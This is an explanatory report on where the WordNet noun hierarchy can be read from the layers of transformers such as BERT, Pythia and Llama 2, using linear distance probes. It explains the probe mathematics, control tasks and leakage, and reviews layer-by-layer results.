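# Where in a transformer's layers the WordNet hypernym tree can be read, and how this changes with model type and size

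## The hypernym tree, the layers of a transformer and the question of depth

WordNet is a database of English that groups words by meaning and links each meaning to a more general one. A wolf is a canine, a canine is a carnivore, and so on up to "entity". A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns each piece of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector in a stack of layers before it produces any output. Researchers have asked whether words that are close together in WordNet also have vectors that are close together inside a model. They can ask this at every layer, so the comparison also bears on where in the stack a word's meaning is put together.

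### Synsets and hypernym links

George Miller and his colleagues at Princeton University built WordNet for use by computer programs. Its unit is the synset, which Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, defines as a set of synonyms that stands for one sense. *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the manual for the Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, lists "dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris" as the three members of the synset for the animal. A search there for the word "dog" returns eight synsets, including those for a frankfurter, a cad, an andiron (a metal support for logs in a fireplace) and the verb "chase". Because WordNet relates senses and a language model receives words, anyone who compares the two has to decide which sense of a word to count.

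A hypernym is a more general term than its hyponym. For example, "animal" is a hypernym of "dog", and "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". The relation is transitive, so if a wolf is a canine and a canine is an animal, a wolf is an animal. WordNet also records other relations, such as opposites and parts of wholes, but the hypernym links give the nouns their overall structure. Bond (2026), in *WordNet Structure*, counts 117,659 synsets in an edition based on WordNet 3.0, of which 82,115 are nouns. According to Debian's *uniqbeg* page of the WordNet manual, all the noun synsets descend from the single root "entity".

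Verbs have no such common root. The 2020 English WordNet has 573 verb roots, according to the documentation of Wn, another Python library, so many pairs of verbs have no path between them. This is one reason to work with nouns alone. Another, given by Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, is that a model tested on several parts of speech could score well merely by telling nouns from verbs.

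### Tree level and tree distance

The tree level of a synset is the number of links from it up to the root. ConceptNet's *en wolf (n, animal)*, a page in a general-knowledge database that draws on WordNet, lists wolf directly under canine. The rest of the chain comes from NLTK: carnivore, placental mammal, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal, organism, living thing, whole, object, physical entity, entity. Wolf is therefore at level 13. Cat is also at level 13, since it reaches carnivore through feline, as the tutorial notebook *nlpa nltk wordnet.ipynb* shows.

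The hypernym of "oak" in CSC's *WordNet* is "tree". In Stanford's *tree.n.01*, the chain continues through woody plant, vascular plant and plant to organism, where it joins the chain for animals. Oak is at level 10. By Wn's count, the deepest noun in the 2020 English WordNet is at level 19.

Tree distance is the number of hypernym links on the shortest path between two synsets. NLTK computes it by listing all the ancestors of both synsets and choosing the shared one that takes the fewest steps to reach:

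d(a, b) = the smallest value, over all shared ancestors c, of (links from a up to c) + (links from b up to c)

A synset counts here as its own ancestor, at zero links. Wolf and cat meet at carnivore, two links above each, so their distance is 4. Dog and cat are also 4 apart, which agrees with the similarity score of 0.2 that NLTK gives for the pair, since that score is 1 divided by the distance plus one. The chains yield these distances for the whole fragment:

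| | dog | wolf | cat | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **wolf** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| **cat** | 4 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| **oak** | 8 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

Most of the table matches intuition. The exception is that dog is five links closer to oak than wolf is, because dog has two parents in WordNet, canine (which it shares with wolf) and domestic animal. Domestic animal sits directly under animal, so the path through it skips the zoological levels from carnivore to chordate. Dog is 8 links from the root by that path and 13 through canine.

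Miller wrote that there is "usually only one hypernym", but some synsets have more than one parent, so the "tree" is strictly a directed acyclic graph. Its links run from specific to general, and no chain of them returns to its starting point. Researchers handle the extra parents differently, so the distance between two synsets can vary from one study to another. Orhan and colleagues take the shortest path through the graph as it stands. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, first turn the graph into a true tree by keeping one parent for each synset, the one that puts it farthest from the root. For dog this rule keeps canine, which raises the distance from dog to oak to 13, the same as for wolf. They then leave out synsets whose words do not qualify for their tests and close up the gaps, which shortens many paths again.

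The links also don't all mark equally large differences in meaning. Zoologists need the step from vertebrate to chordate, but most speakers never use it, yet it counts as much as the step from dog to canine. Orhan and colleagues call their choice of shortest-path distance questionable, and note that a model has less need to place "dog" precisely in relation to "river" than in relation to "cat". The usual way to reduce the problem is to test only whether a model ranks word pairs from near to far in the same order as WordNet, ignoring the exact distances.

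### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common noun such as "dog" is normally one token, while a rare one such as "affenpinscher", a breed that WordNet lists under dog, takes several. The model stores an embedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and these vectors do not change after training. The token "dog" therefore has the same embedding whether the sentence is about a pet or a frankfurter, and "affenpinscher" has no single embedding of its own.

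The layers start from these vectors. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector of each token separately. Both add their result to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, the effect of layer number ℓ on one token is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + the change that layer ℓ computes

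where h(0) is the embedding. The vector h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ; another word for it is activation. Because each layer adds to the vector and does not start afresh, part of the embedding can persist through many layers. Information about the word's sense in a particular sentence, on the other hand, can enter only through attention, and so from the first layer onwards.

At its output, the model has an unembedding vector for each token in the vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the last hidden state with each of these vectors to get one score per token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Some models, such as Google's Gemma, use the same vectors for input and output, while others, such as Meta's Llama 2, keep two separate sets. Embedding and unembedding vectors are fixed for each token. Because they are at the two ends of the network, we can't use evidence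 about them alone to tell what happens in the layers between.

### Encoders and decoders

Transformers differ in which parts of the text attention can use. In an encoder such as BERT, attention covers the words on both sides of a token, and the model is trained to fill in masked tokens. In a decoder, such as the GPT, Llama and Gemma models, attention excludes later tokens, and the model is trained to predict the next token.

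In the sentence "The dog held the burning logs in place", an encoder can use "burning logs" to shift its hidden state for "dog" from the animal towards the andiron. A decoder cannot make this shift because it has processed only "The dog" at that position, though its hidden states for later words, such as "logs" or "place", may reflect the right reading. Similarly, when a noun takes several tokens, a decoder has the whole noun available only at the last token, whereas an encoder can combine the pieces at any of them.

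Decoders and encoders also use their final layers differently. A decoder uses its last hidden state at "dog" to predict the next token, perhaps "barked" or "is". That prediction depends on what kind of animal a dog is, but also on grammar and the topic of the text, and only indirectly on the identity of the word "dog". An encoder uses its last hidden state to predict the token at the same position. Reading word meaning from the last layer may therefore give different results for the two designs even if both have learned the same things about dogs.

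### Comparing models of different sizes

The smaller standard version of BERT has 12 layers. Llama 2 has 32 in its 7-billion-parameter version and 40 in its 13-billion-parameter version (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Layer 10 is therefore near the end of the smaller BERT but only a quarter of the way through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. For this reason, comparisons use relative depth, the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Relative depth is 0 at the input and 1 at the output, so layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 20 of 40.

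Comparing models by relative depth assumes that a larger model spreads the same sequence of operations over more layers. But some operations may take a fixed number of layers whatever the model's size. If combining the tokens of a word always took six layers, for example, it would end at relative depth 0.5 in a 12-layer model and 0.15 in a 40-layer one. It would seem to move towards the input as models grow, even though it still ended at the same layer. For claims about model size, it therefore helps to look at absolute layer numbers as well.

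### Three possible profiles

A layer profile is a score computed at each layer and plotted against depth. Here the score measures how well distances between hidden states reproduce the order of the tree distances. A score of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation. Researchers usually train a linear map first to bring out the relevant part of the hidden states. Three of the profile's possible shapes correspond to different ideas of how a model arrives at word meaning.

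If the score is high from the start and later layers add little, this suggests that most of the hypernym tree is already in the embeddings and that the model looks up a word's class more than it computes it. This is plausible because Nava and Wyart find tree-like structure in word2vec embeddings, an older kind of word vector that reflects which words occur near each other and involves no transformer layers. A high early score could also simply come from shared words, since "hunting dog" and "dog" are close in WordNet and both contain "dog". Orhan and colleagues raise this point about shared sounds in speech models, and shared tokens can have the same effect in text models.

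If the hypernym tree became easier to read at every layer up to the output, this would suggest that each layer adds something to the classification and that the model has it in its clearest form when it chooses its output. One reason to expect this is that Nava and Wyart find tree-like structure at the output end too, in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small decoder. This argument is weaker than it seems for decoders, because the last hidden state at "dog" has to match the unembedding vectors of likely next words, which may be far from "dog" in WordNet.

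The remaining possibility is a rise followed by a fall, which Orhan and colleagues report for the decoders they tested. On the simplest account, the early layers combine the tokens of a word and determine its meaning, the middle layers hold the result, and the late layers convert it into a prediction. Orhan and colleagues interpret the rise this way, as several steps of computation that merge the token embeddings and move them into position. The fall is harder to interpret. The model may discard the information once it has used it, other information may come to dominate the distances, or the tree may still be there in a form that a linear map cannot extract. The profile alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart, and they have different implications for where meaning "is".

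Few models have a measured profile. Apart from BERT, the direct evidence comes largely from Orhan and colleagues, who studied two families of text models, Pythia and Llama 2. The Pythia models are decoders trained on the same English text, in sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and there are two Llama 2 models. Both families date from 2023, and far larger models have appeared since. A general claim about "transformers" would therefore extrapolate from a few cases. Other evidence is also needed, from tests of whether a model represents single parent-child pairs, experiments that change a hidden state and observe the output, predictions from word statistics, and studies that follow a word's form and sense through the layers without using the whole tree.

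## How a distance probe gives each layer a score

A hidden state reflects a word's spelling, grammar and context as well as its meaning, so the distance between two hidden states is a poor guide to how far apart the words are in WordNet. Researchers therefore leave the language model unchanged and train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of words from their hidden states. A distance probe predicts the distance between words in the WordNet tree. How well it does this from a layer's hidden states is that layer's score, and the scores across layers form the layer profile.

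### The structural probe

The distance probe comes from research on grammar. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) used it to look for parse trees in BERT and in ELMo, an older model with recurrent layers instead of attention. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. To use the probe for WordNet, researchers replace these distances with the distances between synsets in the hypernym tree.

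The probe is a matrix B. It turns a hidden state, a list of m numbers, into a list of k numbers, where k is at most m. For two words i and j with hidden states h_i and h_j, the predicted distance is

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

The probe computes the squared distance between two hidden states by subtracting one from the other, applying B to the difference, squaring each of the resulting numbers and adding them up. If two hidden states have only two coordinates and differ by 3 in the first and 5 in the second, their plain squared distance is 9 + 25 = 34. If B keeps only the first coordinate, the squared distance is 9. In this way B can remove differences that have nothing to do with the tree.

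Training looks for the B that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum over sentences of (1/n²) × (sum over word pairs of |d_T(i, j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)²|)

Here d_T is the true tree distance and n is the number of words in the sentence. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating, since they have many more word pairs. Orhan and colleagues train on sets of 12 nouns instead, because their WordNet data contain no sentences. Each layer gets its own B, and its score comes from words or sentences held out of training.

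Hewitt and Manning compare the tree distance with the squared distance because this consistently worked better than using the unsquared distance. A possible reason is that squared distances can match a tree exactly, given enough dimensions. If each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two points equals the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't match even a tree of one parent with three children. Each child would have to be at distance 1 from the parent and 2 from every other child, so the parent would have to be halfway between each pair of children, which is impossible for three separate points. An exact fit to WordNet using squared distances would still need about as many dimensions as there are links, so in practice the probe can only approximate the tree.

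Distances alone do not reveal which of two linked synsets is the hypernym. For this Hewitt and Manning train a companion probe with its own matrix, which predicts a word's tree level from the squared length of its mapped vector:

‖h_i‖_B² = (B h_i)ᵀ (B h_i)

The training objective has the same form, but uses tree levels instead of distances and n instead of n². If two synsets are one link apart, the one with the shorter vector should be the hypernym.

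### Why the map is linear

A small neural network would often predict the distances better than a linear map, but it might learn the tree itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task, as long as the hidden states preserve the input. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes the usual remedy of giving probes few parameters so that they do not "dig" for information.

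Hewitt and Liang measured the problem on ELMo's first layer. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe to predict random labels, one for each word in the vocabulary. A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels. A neural network with one hidden layer was barely better on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the random labels right because its extra flexibility helped it memorise words.

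The linear probe also memorised a good deal. A linear map from the 5,120 numbers in a hidden state of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 200 dimensions has just over a million adjustable entries, and Orhan and colleagues have 35,352 nouns to train and test it on. Their argument for linear maps is instead that each neuron in a network starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can directly use whatever a linear map can extract.

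However, a linear probe misses information stored in other forms. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word depends on. Even after they tuned the probes to resist memorising, the best neural network was still more accurate than the simpler bilinear probe, at 92.8% compared with 91.0%.

### A worked example

This example uses the nouns "dog", "cat", "tree" (the plant) and "oak". The hypernym chains in NLTK give each of the six pairs a different tree distance. The vectors below are invented. They represent the nouns' positions after each layer's own map has reduced the hidden states to two dimensions.

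| Invented vectors | dog | cat | tree | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Middle layer | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Late layer | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (4, 0) |

At the early layer, "dog" and "tree" differ by 2 in the first coordinate and by 4 in the second, so their squared distance is 4 + 16 = 20. The other pairs work the same way:

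| Pair | Tree distance | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak–tree | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| dog–cat | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| dog–tree | 7 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| dog–oak | 8 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| cat–tree | 12 | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| cat–oak | 13 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | **0.20** | **1.00** | **0.49** |

For the Spearman correlation, rank the pairs from nearest to farthest, once by tree distance and once by squared distance. If D is the difference between a pair's two ranks and there are N pairs without ties, the correlation is

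1 − 6 × (sum of D²) / (N(N² − 1))

With six pairs this comes to 1 − (sum of D²)/35. By tree distance, the pairs in the table have ranks 1 to 6 from top to bottom. At the early layer their ranks are 4, 1, 5, 2, 6 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 28 and the score is 0.20. At the late layer they add up to 18. (Real WordNet data contain many ties, and tied pairs share the average of their ranks.)

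The early layer places the three-letter words close together, as might happen if the vectors still reflected spelling. The late layer places "dog" and "tree" closest together, as might happen in a decoder about to predict the next word, since "house" can follow both. The middle layer scores 1 even though its squared distances are off by 10 links in total. These errors add to the training loss, but the Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the distances. Orhan and colleagues say they use the Spearman correlation as their score, but an appendix table labels the WordNet scores as Pearson correlations, which depend on the values themselves.

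A layer can score high without capturing the tree in detail. In this example, a layer that placed both animals at one point and both plants at another would still score 0.83.

### Choices that change the profile

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, trained WordNet distance probes on the 24-layer version of BERT. Orhan and colleagues did so on Pythia and Llama 2. Their set-ups differ in almost every respect:

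| | Limisiewicz and Mareček | Orhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | noun–noun and verb–verb pairs within a sentence | nouns from the whole WordNet graph |
| Input | full sentences | nouns without context |
| Choice of synset | look-up by dictionary form and part of speech | nouns selected to limit ambiguity |
| Dimensions after mapping | up to 1,024 | 200 |
| Test data | new sentences, in which words can recur | new synsets |

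The height of the scores is therefore not comparable between the two studies, and several of these choices can also move the peak.

A sentence often has only a few nouns, so each correlation uses very few pairs. In the worked example, a sentence without "oak" would leave three pairs, and the early layer's score would rise from 0.20 to 1, equal to the middle layer's. In the whole graph, most pairs come from distant branches, which gives more weight to broad classes such as animals and plants.

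Word order can also affect a probe's results when the words appear in sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) that probes for parse trees are biased towards treating neighbouring words as linked. A WordNet probe could develop a similar bias if nouns that occur close together tend to be related in meaning. Limisiewicz and Mareček read a word's position most accurately in BERT's lower layers, so this bias would raise those layers' scores.

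Limisiewicz and Mareček include verbs but leave out noun–verb pairs, so their distance probe cannot score higher by telling nouns from verbs. Their tree-level probe can, because it covers the nouns and verbs of a sentence together, and most verbs are only a few links from a root while most nouns are much further down. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a probe could read part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer of BERT. Using part of speech as a shortcut would therefore tend to raise the tree-level probe's scores at every layer and make the differences between layers smaller.

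When a noun appears in a sentence, the score may rise from one layer to the next because attention resolves which sense of the noun is meant. When the noun appears alone, any rise must come from merging its tokens or from what the model has learned about the word in general. Because a lone noun has no context to resolve its sense, Orhan and colleagues tried to avoid ambiguous nouns. They represented each synset with the word it shares with the fewest other synsets. Where that word was still ambiguous, they dropped the most specific senses, 9,593 synsets without hyponyms, reasoning that a word without context should be taken in its general sense.

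Limisiewicz and Mareček look up each word by its dictionary form and part of speech, which can't separate two senses of the same noun. If the look-up returns the animal for every "dog", a layer that correctly represents a particular "dog" as a frankfurter will score lower than a layer that does not. Such errors would move the peak towards the input.

A word split into several tokens has several hidden states at each layer. Hewitt and Manning average them, as does *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026). In a decoder, the average includes hidden states computed without the word's later tokens. Using only the last token's hidden state avoids this, but at the earliest layers that state holds little information beyond the word's final letters. The profile will therefore start lower and rise more steeply than with averaging.

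The number of dimensions after mapping limits how much detail the probe can use. For parse trees, Hewitt and Manning found no gain beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. WordNet distances may need more. Limisiewicz and Mareček used a version of the probe that separates rotation from stretching, and found that 189 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions were enough for parse distances and 263 for WordNet distances. How freely the map can transform the coordinates can affect which layer scores highest even more. With an unrestricted linear map, WordNet distances were easiest to read at layer 6 of 24, with a score of 0.82. When the map could only stretch or shrink the existing coordinates, the best layer was 13 and the score was 0.56.

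Orhan and colleagues use the same training settings for every layer of a model, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) also keeps them the same across models. This makes the layers comparable but can still favour some of them, because hidden states often grow longer with depth and the same step size may suit some lengths better than others.

A layer's score also depends on which tree the probe is trained to recover. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained the same probe on parse trees drawn in two ways. For Basque and Turkish, one scheme fitted better, mostly in BERT's first four and last two layers. Its advantage shrank in layers 7 and 8, where scores were highest. The corresponding choice for WordNet is how to treat synsets with two parents, such as dog.

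### Lexical leakage

A test score can be too high because of lexical leakage, which occurs when the probe has seen the test words, or parts of them, in training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example that a probe can learn to label "walk" as a verb merely by recognising the word. Similarly, a distance probe can learn to recognise "dog" and map it to a suitable position. It will then get test pairs with "dog" right even if the hidden states have no tree-like arrangement.

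Splitting the data by sentence, as Limisiewicz and Mareček do, leaves common nouns in both the training and test data. Splitting by token can still separate forms of the same word. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tests for WordNet categories in Pythia's unembedding vectors, and its main split can put "dog" in the training data and "Dog" in the test data, so the study repeats the test with all forms of a word on the same side.

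Orhan and colleagues split the data by synset, so each synset is in either the training set or the test set, but "dog" can be in training while "hunting dog" is in the test. They also put about a fifth of each category, from mammals down to much smaller groups, in the test set. The probe therefore has to place new words in familiar categories, which is easier than placing a whole branch of the tree that was missing from training.

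Leakage can also move the peak towards the early layers, where a memorising probe can recognise words most easily. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026) finds that word identity is prominent in the early layers of modern language models and weakens with depth. Hewitt and Liang found a case in ELMo where this may have reversed the order of the layers. Their linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. On random labels it scored 71.2% and 65.2%. The difference between the real and random scores, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the first layer and 31.4 for the second.

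### Controls

Hewitt and Liang call their random-label test a control task. Each word always has the same label, but the label is random, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. An equivalent for WordNet would leave the tree as it is and shuffle the nouns among the synsets, so that "dog" might end up in the place of "piano". *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffles the correct answers ten times and reports

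1 − (error on the real task) / (average error on the shuffled task)

The result is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that scores no higher on the real answers than on shuffled ones. Shuffling is most informative when the same words appear in training and test. If every test word is new, the shuffled score will be near chance at every layer, however much the probe has memorised.

Limisiewicz and Mareček used randomly generated trees and measured the score on the training data, where memorising shows most clearly. Their standard distance probe reached 0.24 on these trees, and random-tree scores stayed steady across the layers. The probe's general capacity to memorise trees is therefore unlikely to explain how their WordNet scores vary by layer. The result is weaker evidence about leakage, unless each word kept the same place in all the random trees, as it does in WordNet.

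*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of control tasks. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5% of random part-of-speech labels right. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another test suggested the opposite. One explanation is that hidden states identify the word, so a high control score partly reflects the information in them, not only the probe's capacity to memorise.

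Another control is an untrained network with the same design as the model but random weights. Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained recurrent layer and got a Spearman correlation of 0.73 for parse distances, compared with 0.83 for ELMo's first trained layer and 0.87 for the larger BERT. For WordNet, an untrained text model would show how much of the score comes from shared tokens, since "dog" and "hunting dog" would both include the same random embedding for "dog". The random network in Orhan and colleagues' noun profile is a speech model, so it cannot provide this control for Pythia or Llama 2.

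Speech models trained on music, environmental sounds or French scored in the same range on WordNet distances as models trained on English speech, which suggests that most of the English models' score reflected sound rather than meaning.

Another check compares the probe's output with a simpler structure. For parse trees, *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses a chain that links each word only to its neighbours. The probe's output for the model trained on non-speech sounds matched the chain better than the true trees, while its output for the models trained on speech came to match the true trees better. For WordNet, the simpler structure could be a handful of broad classes, such as the animals and plants that were enough for a score of 0.83 in the worked example.

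The simplest control replaces each noun's hidden state with a fixed random vector, which identifies the noun but contains nothing about its meaning. If the probe still scores clearly above zero on the test set, some nouns must occur in both the training and test sets. This control doesn't detect leakage through tokens shared by different nouns, but an untrained network can reveal it.

### Flat curves and error bars

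Many profiles stay near their maximum across a wide range of layers. In the 40-layer Llama 2, Orhan and colleagues found 34 layers where the scores for WordNet and for parse trees were both above 80% of their respective maximums. A best layer can't be identified on such a curve without knowing how much the scores vary by chance.

Limisiewicz and Mareček report a standard deviation of 0.008 over six runs for the standard probe on WordNet distances. If the errors at two layers are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.008, or about 0.011. A difference of less than about 0.02 between two single runs could therefore easily be due to chance. Picking the highest score also introduces an upward bias. If all 24 layers were equally good, the highest score would still be about 0.016 above their true level by chance.

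Repeated runs on the same data capture only the randomness of training, but the scores also depend on the choice of words. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* therefore plots the spread over five divisions of the data. In whole-graph data, the 35,352 nouns form about 625 million pairs, but each noun is in 35,351 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Error bars that treat each pair as a separate observation will be much too small. Resampling the nouns gives more accurate error bars.

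The best layer can also depend on the method. Kulmizev and colleagues found parse trees easiest to read at layers 7 and 8 of a 12-layer multilingual BERT, whereas earlier work with a different kind of probe had placed syntax at layers 5 and 6. A weighted average of all the layers tended to do better than any single layer. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim conclude in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) that the information for a single task is spread over several layers, and that combining layers may be more useful than choosing the best one.

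### What a peak can show

Even a sharp peak in the score shows only where a linear map can most easily recover the order of the tree distances, and the model may have computed that information in a different layer. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, information added at layer 5 can still be present at layer 20. The score may keep rising between those layers because unrelated information fades or because later layers rearrange what is already there.

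The layers where the score rises are therefore better evidence of where the model computes a noun's class than the layer where the score is highest. They can also be misleading if the model first represents the class non-linearly and only later converts it to a form that a linear map can recover.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model uses the information at that layer. *Amnesic Probing* removes a property from the hidden states at one layer and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting words. When the input contained no masked words, removing part of speech from BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although a probe could read it easily at every layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that in models that squeeze their middle-layer hidden states into few dimensions, changing those states was less effective at steering the output, yet probe accuracy stayed high. Orhan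 and colleagues likewise take their WordNet scores as evidence about what a model represents, not about how it makes its predictions.

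## Distance probes on BERT

Limisiewicz and Mareček appear to have been the first to measure WordNet distances layer by layer in a transformer, as part of a study of the probe itself. They wanted a probe that would show which directions in a hidden state encode a given structure, and used WordNet as a second kind of tree alongside the parse tree.

They probed the larger English BERT, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers. They took 12,543 training sentences and 2,077 test sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of parsed web text. Besides the probes for WordNet distance and tree level, they trained the same kinds of probe on parse trees, word order and random trees.

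They computed the Spearman correlation within sentences, averaged it over sentences of the same length, and then averaged those averages over lengths from 5 to 50 words. A few long sentences can therefore count as much as many short ones.

### A rotation and a scaling vector

The basic probe multiplies the difference between two hidden states by a matrix B. Any such matrix can be written as a product of three simpler ones, its singular value decomposition:

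B = U D Vᵀ

U and Vᵀ are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. D is diagonal, so it only multiplies each coordinate by a factor of its own. If x stands for the difference h_i − h_j, the squared distance becomes

(U D Vᵀ x)ᵀ (U D Vᵀ x) = xᵀ V D Uᵀ U D Vᵀ x = (D Vᵀ x)ᵀ (D Vᵀ x)

U drops out because UᵀU is the identity matrix, so rotating all the mapped vectors together does not change the distances between them. This leaves one rotation, Vᵀ, and a list of 1,024 factors, which Limisiewicz and Mareček call the scaling vector. The probe rotates the difference between two vectors, multiplies each new coordinate by its factor, squares the results and adds them up.

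The rotation matters because the useful direction may not line up with any single coordinate. For example, if hidden states have two coordinates and two word pairs differ by (3, 5) and (3, −5), multiplying the coordinates by a and b gives both pairs a squared distance of 9a² + 25b², so scaling alone cannot distinguish them. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the squared coordinates of the differences 32 and 2 for the first pair, and 2 and 32 for the second. A scaling vector of (1, 0) then gives the pairs squared distances of 32 and 2.

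Since every B has this form, the new probe can express exactly the same distances as the old one, and any difference in their scores must come from training. During training, a penalty keeps V close to orthogonal:

0.05 × (‖VᵀV − I‖² + ‖VVᵀ − I‖²)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the penalty is zero when V is exactly orthogonal. The training problem is no longer convex, as the authors acknowledge, so training can settle on a solution that is not the best one. But several tasks can now share one rotation, each with its own scaling vector, so we can see whether they use the same directions. Two separately trained matrices B would have different rotations, so their coordinates could not be matched.

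### Scores and best layers

The table gives the highest score for each structure and, in brackets, the layer where it occurred. The scores for random trees come from the training data.

| | Standard probe | Rotation and scaling | Scaling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet tree distance | 0.816 (6) | 0.803 (6) | 0.560 (13) |
| WordNet tree level | 0.892 (8) | 0.882 (8) | 0.572 (13) |
| Parse-tree distance | 0.843 (17) | 0.842 (17) | 0.513 (18) |
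| Parse-tree level | 0.856 (18) | 0.858 (17) | 0.459 (17) |
| Random-tree distance | 0.242 (19) | 0.220 (18) | 0.149 (17) |
| Random-tree level | 0.206 (17) | 0.136 (18) | 0.008 (6) |

With a rotation, the WordNet scores peak at a relative depth of 0.25 for distance and 0.33 for level. The parse-tree scores peak about ten layers later, at around 0.7. Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained probes on several tasks at once. The best layer was then 6 or 7 for WordNet distance and 6 to 9 for WordNet level, while the parse-tree peaks stayed at layer 16 or 17. The WordNet scores therefore peak before the parse-tree scores whether the probes are trained on one task or several.

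This order is plausible because a noun's place in WordNet depends mostly on the noun, while its place in a parse tree depends on the rest of the sentence. The probes covered the outputs of the 24 layers but not the embeddings below them, so the profile doesn't show whether the WordNet score climbed steeply by layer 6 or was already nearly as high at the input.

There is also some doubt about how pronounced the tree-distance peak is. In the paper's first version, from 2020, layer 6 also scored best, at 0.905, but the authors described the tree-distance scores as steady across all layers. The version published in 2021 reports a score about 0.1 lower and places lexical information in the "mid-lower" layers. The results for tree level and for parse trees barely changed between versions, so the revision must have affected WordNet distances in particular, but the published paper does not discuss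 the change. The evidence for a peak is firmer for tree level than for tree distance.

Removing the rotation has a much larger effect than any of these choices. It moves the WordNet distance peak from layer 6 to layer 13 but barely moves the parse-tree peaks. At layer 6, the WordNet tree is easy to read only along directions that combine several coordinates. The individual coordinates line up with the tree somewhat better near the middle of the network, so someone who only reweighted BERT's coordinates would conclude that word classes are clearest there. The profile with the rotation better indicates what the model itself could use, since later layers can combine coordinates too.

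### How many directions the tree takes up

Training shrank most entries of the scaling vector to between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻³⁰. Limisiewicz and Mareček removed every direction with a weight below 10⁻⁴ and found the scores unchanged. This left 19 directions for WordNet tree level and 263 for tree distance.

One reason for the difference is that a tree-level probe only has to predict one number per word, while a distance probe also has to separate branches such as animals, plants and tools. The tree-level probe can also improve its score by distinguishing nouns from verbs.

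Training kept 263 directions, but fewer do almost as well. With a penalty on the number of directions, 92 still gave a score of 0.792 for tree distance, and 52 gave 0.737. For tree level, 10 directions gave 0.836. Deleting a random half of the 263 lowered the tree-distance score from 0.805 to 0.722, whereas the same treatment lowered the score for a word's position in the sentence from 0.983 to 0.526. Information about WordNet distance is therefore spread across many directions, and the probe does not depend on any small group of them.

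About twenty dimensions are enough for only one of the two quantities, tree level, although *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as applying to both.

### Separate directions for WordNet and grammar

Using one rotation for all the tasks made it possible to count the directions that WordNet distance and parse-tree distance had in common. The last column below, calculated for this report, gives the overlap expected if each task's directions had been picked at random from the 1,024. This expected overlap is the product of the two tasks' direction counts divided by 1,024.

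| Layer | Directions for parse distance | Directions for WordNet distance | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 551 | 43 | 59 |
| 6 | 81 | 346 | 2 | 27 |
| 16 | 126 | 131 | 0 | 16 |
| 24 | 463 | 173 | 82 | 78 |

At layers 6 and 16, near the two peaks, the directions are almost completely separate. At the last layer, they overlap about as much as expected by chance. WordNet tree level, by contrast, uses largely the same directions as WordNet distance. At layer 16, the two share 18 of the 20 directions that tree level needs.

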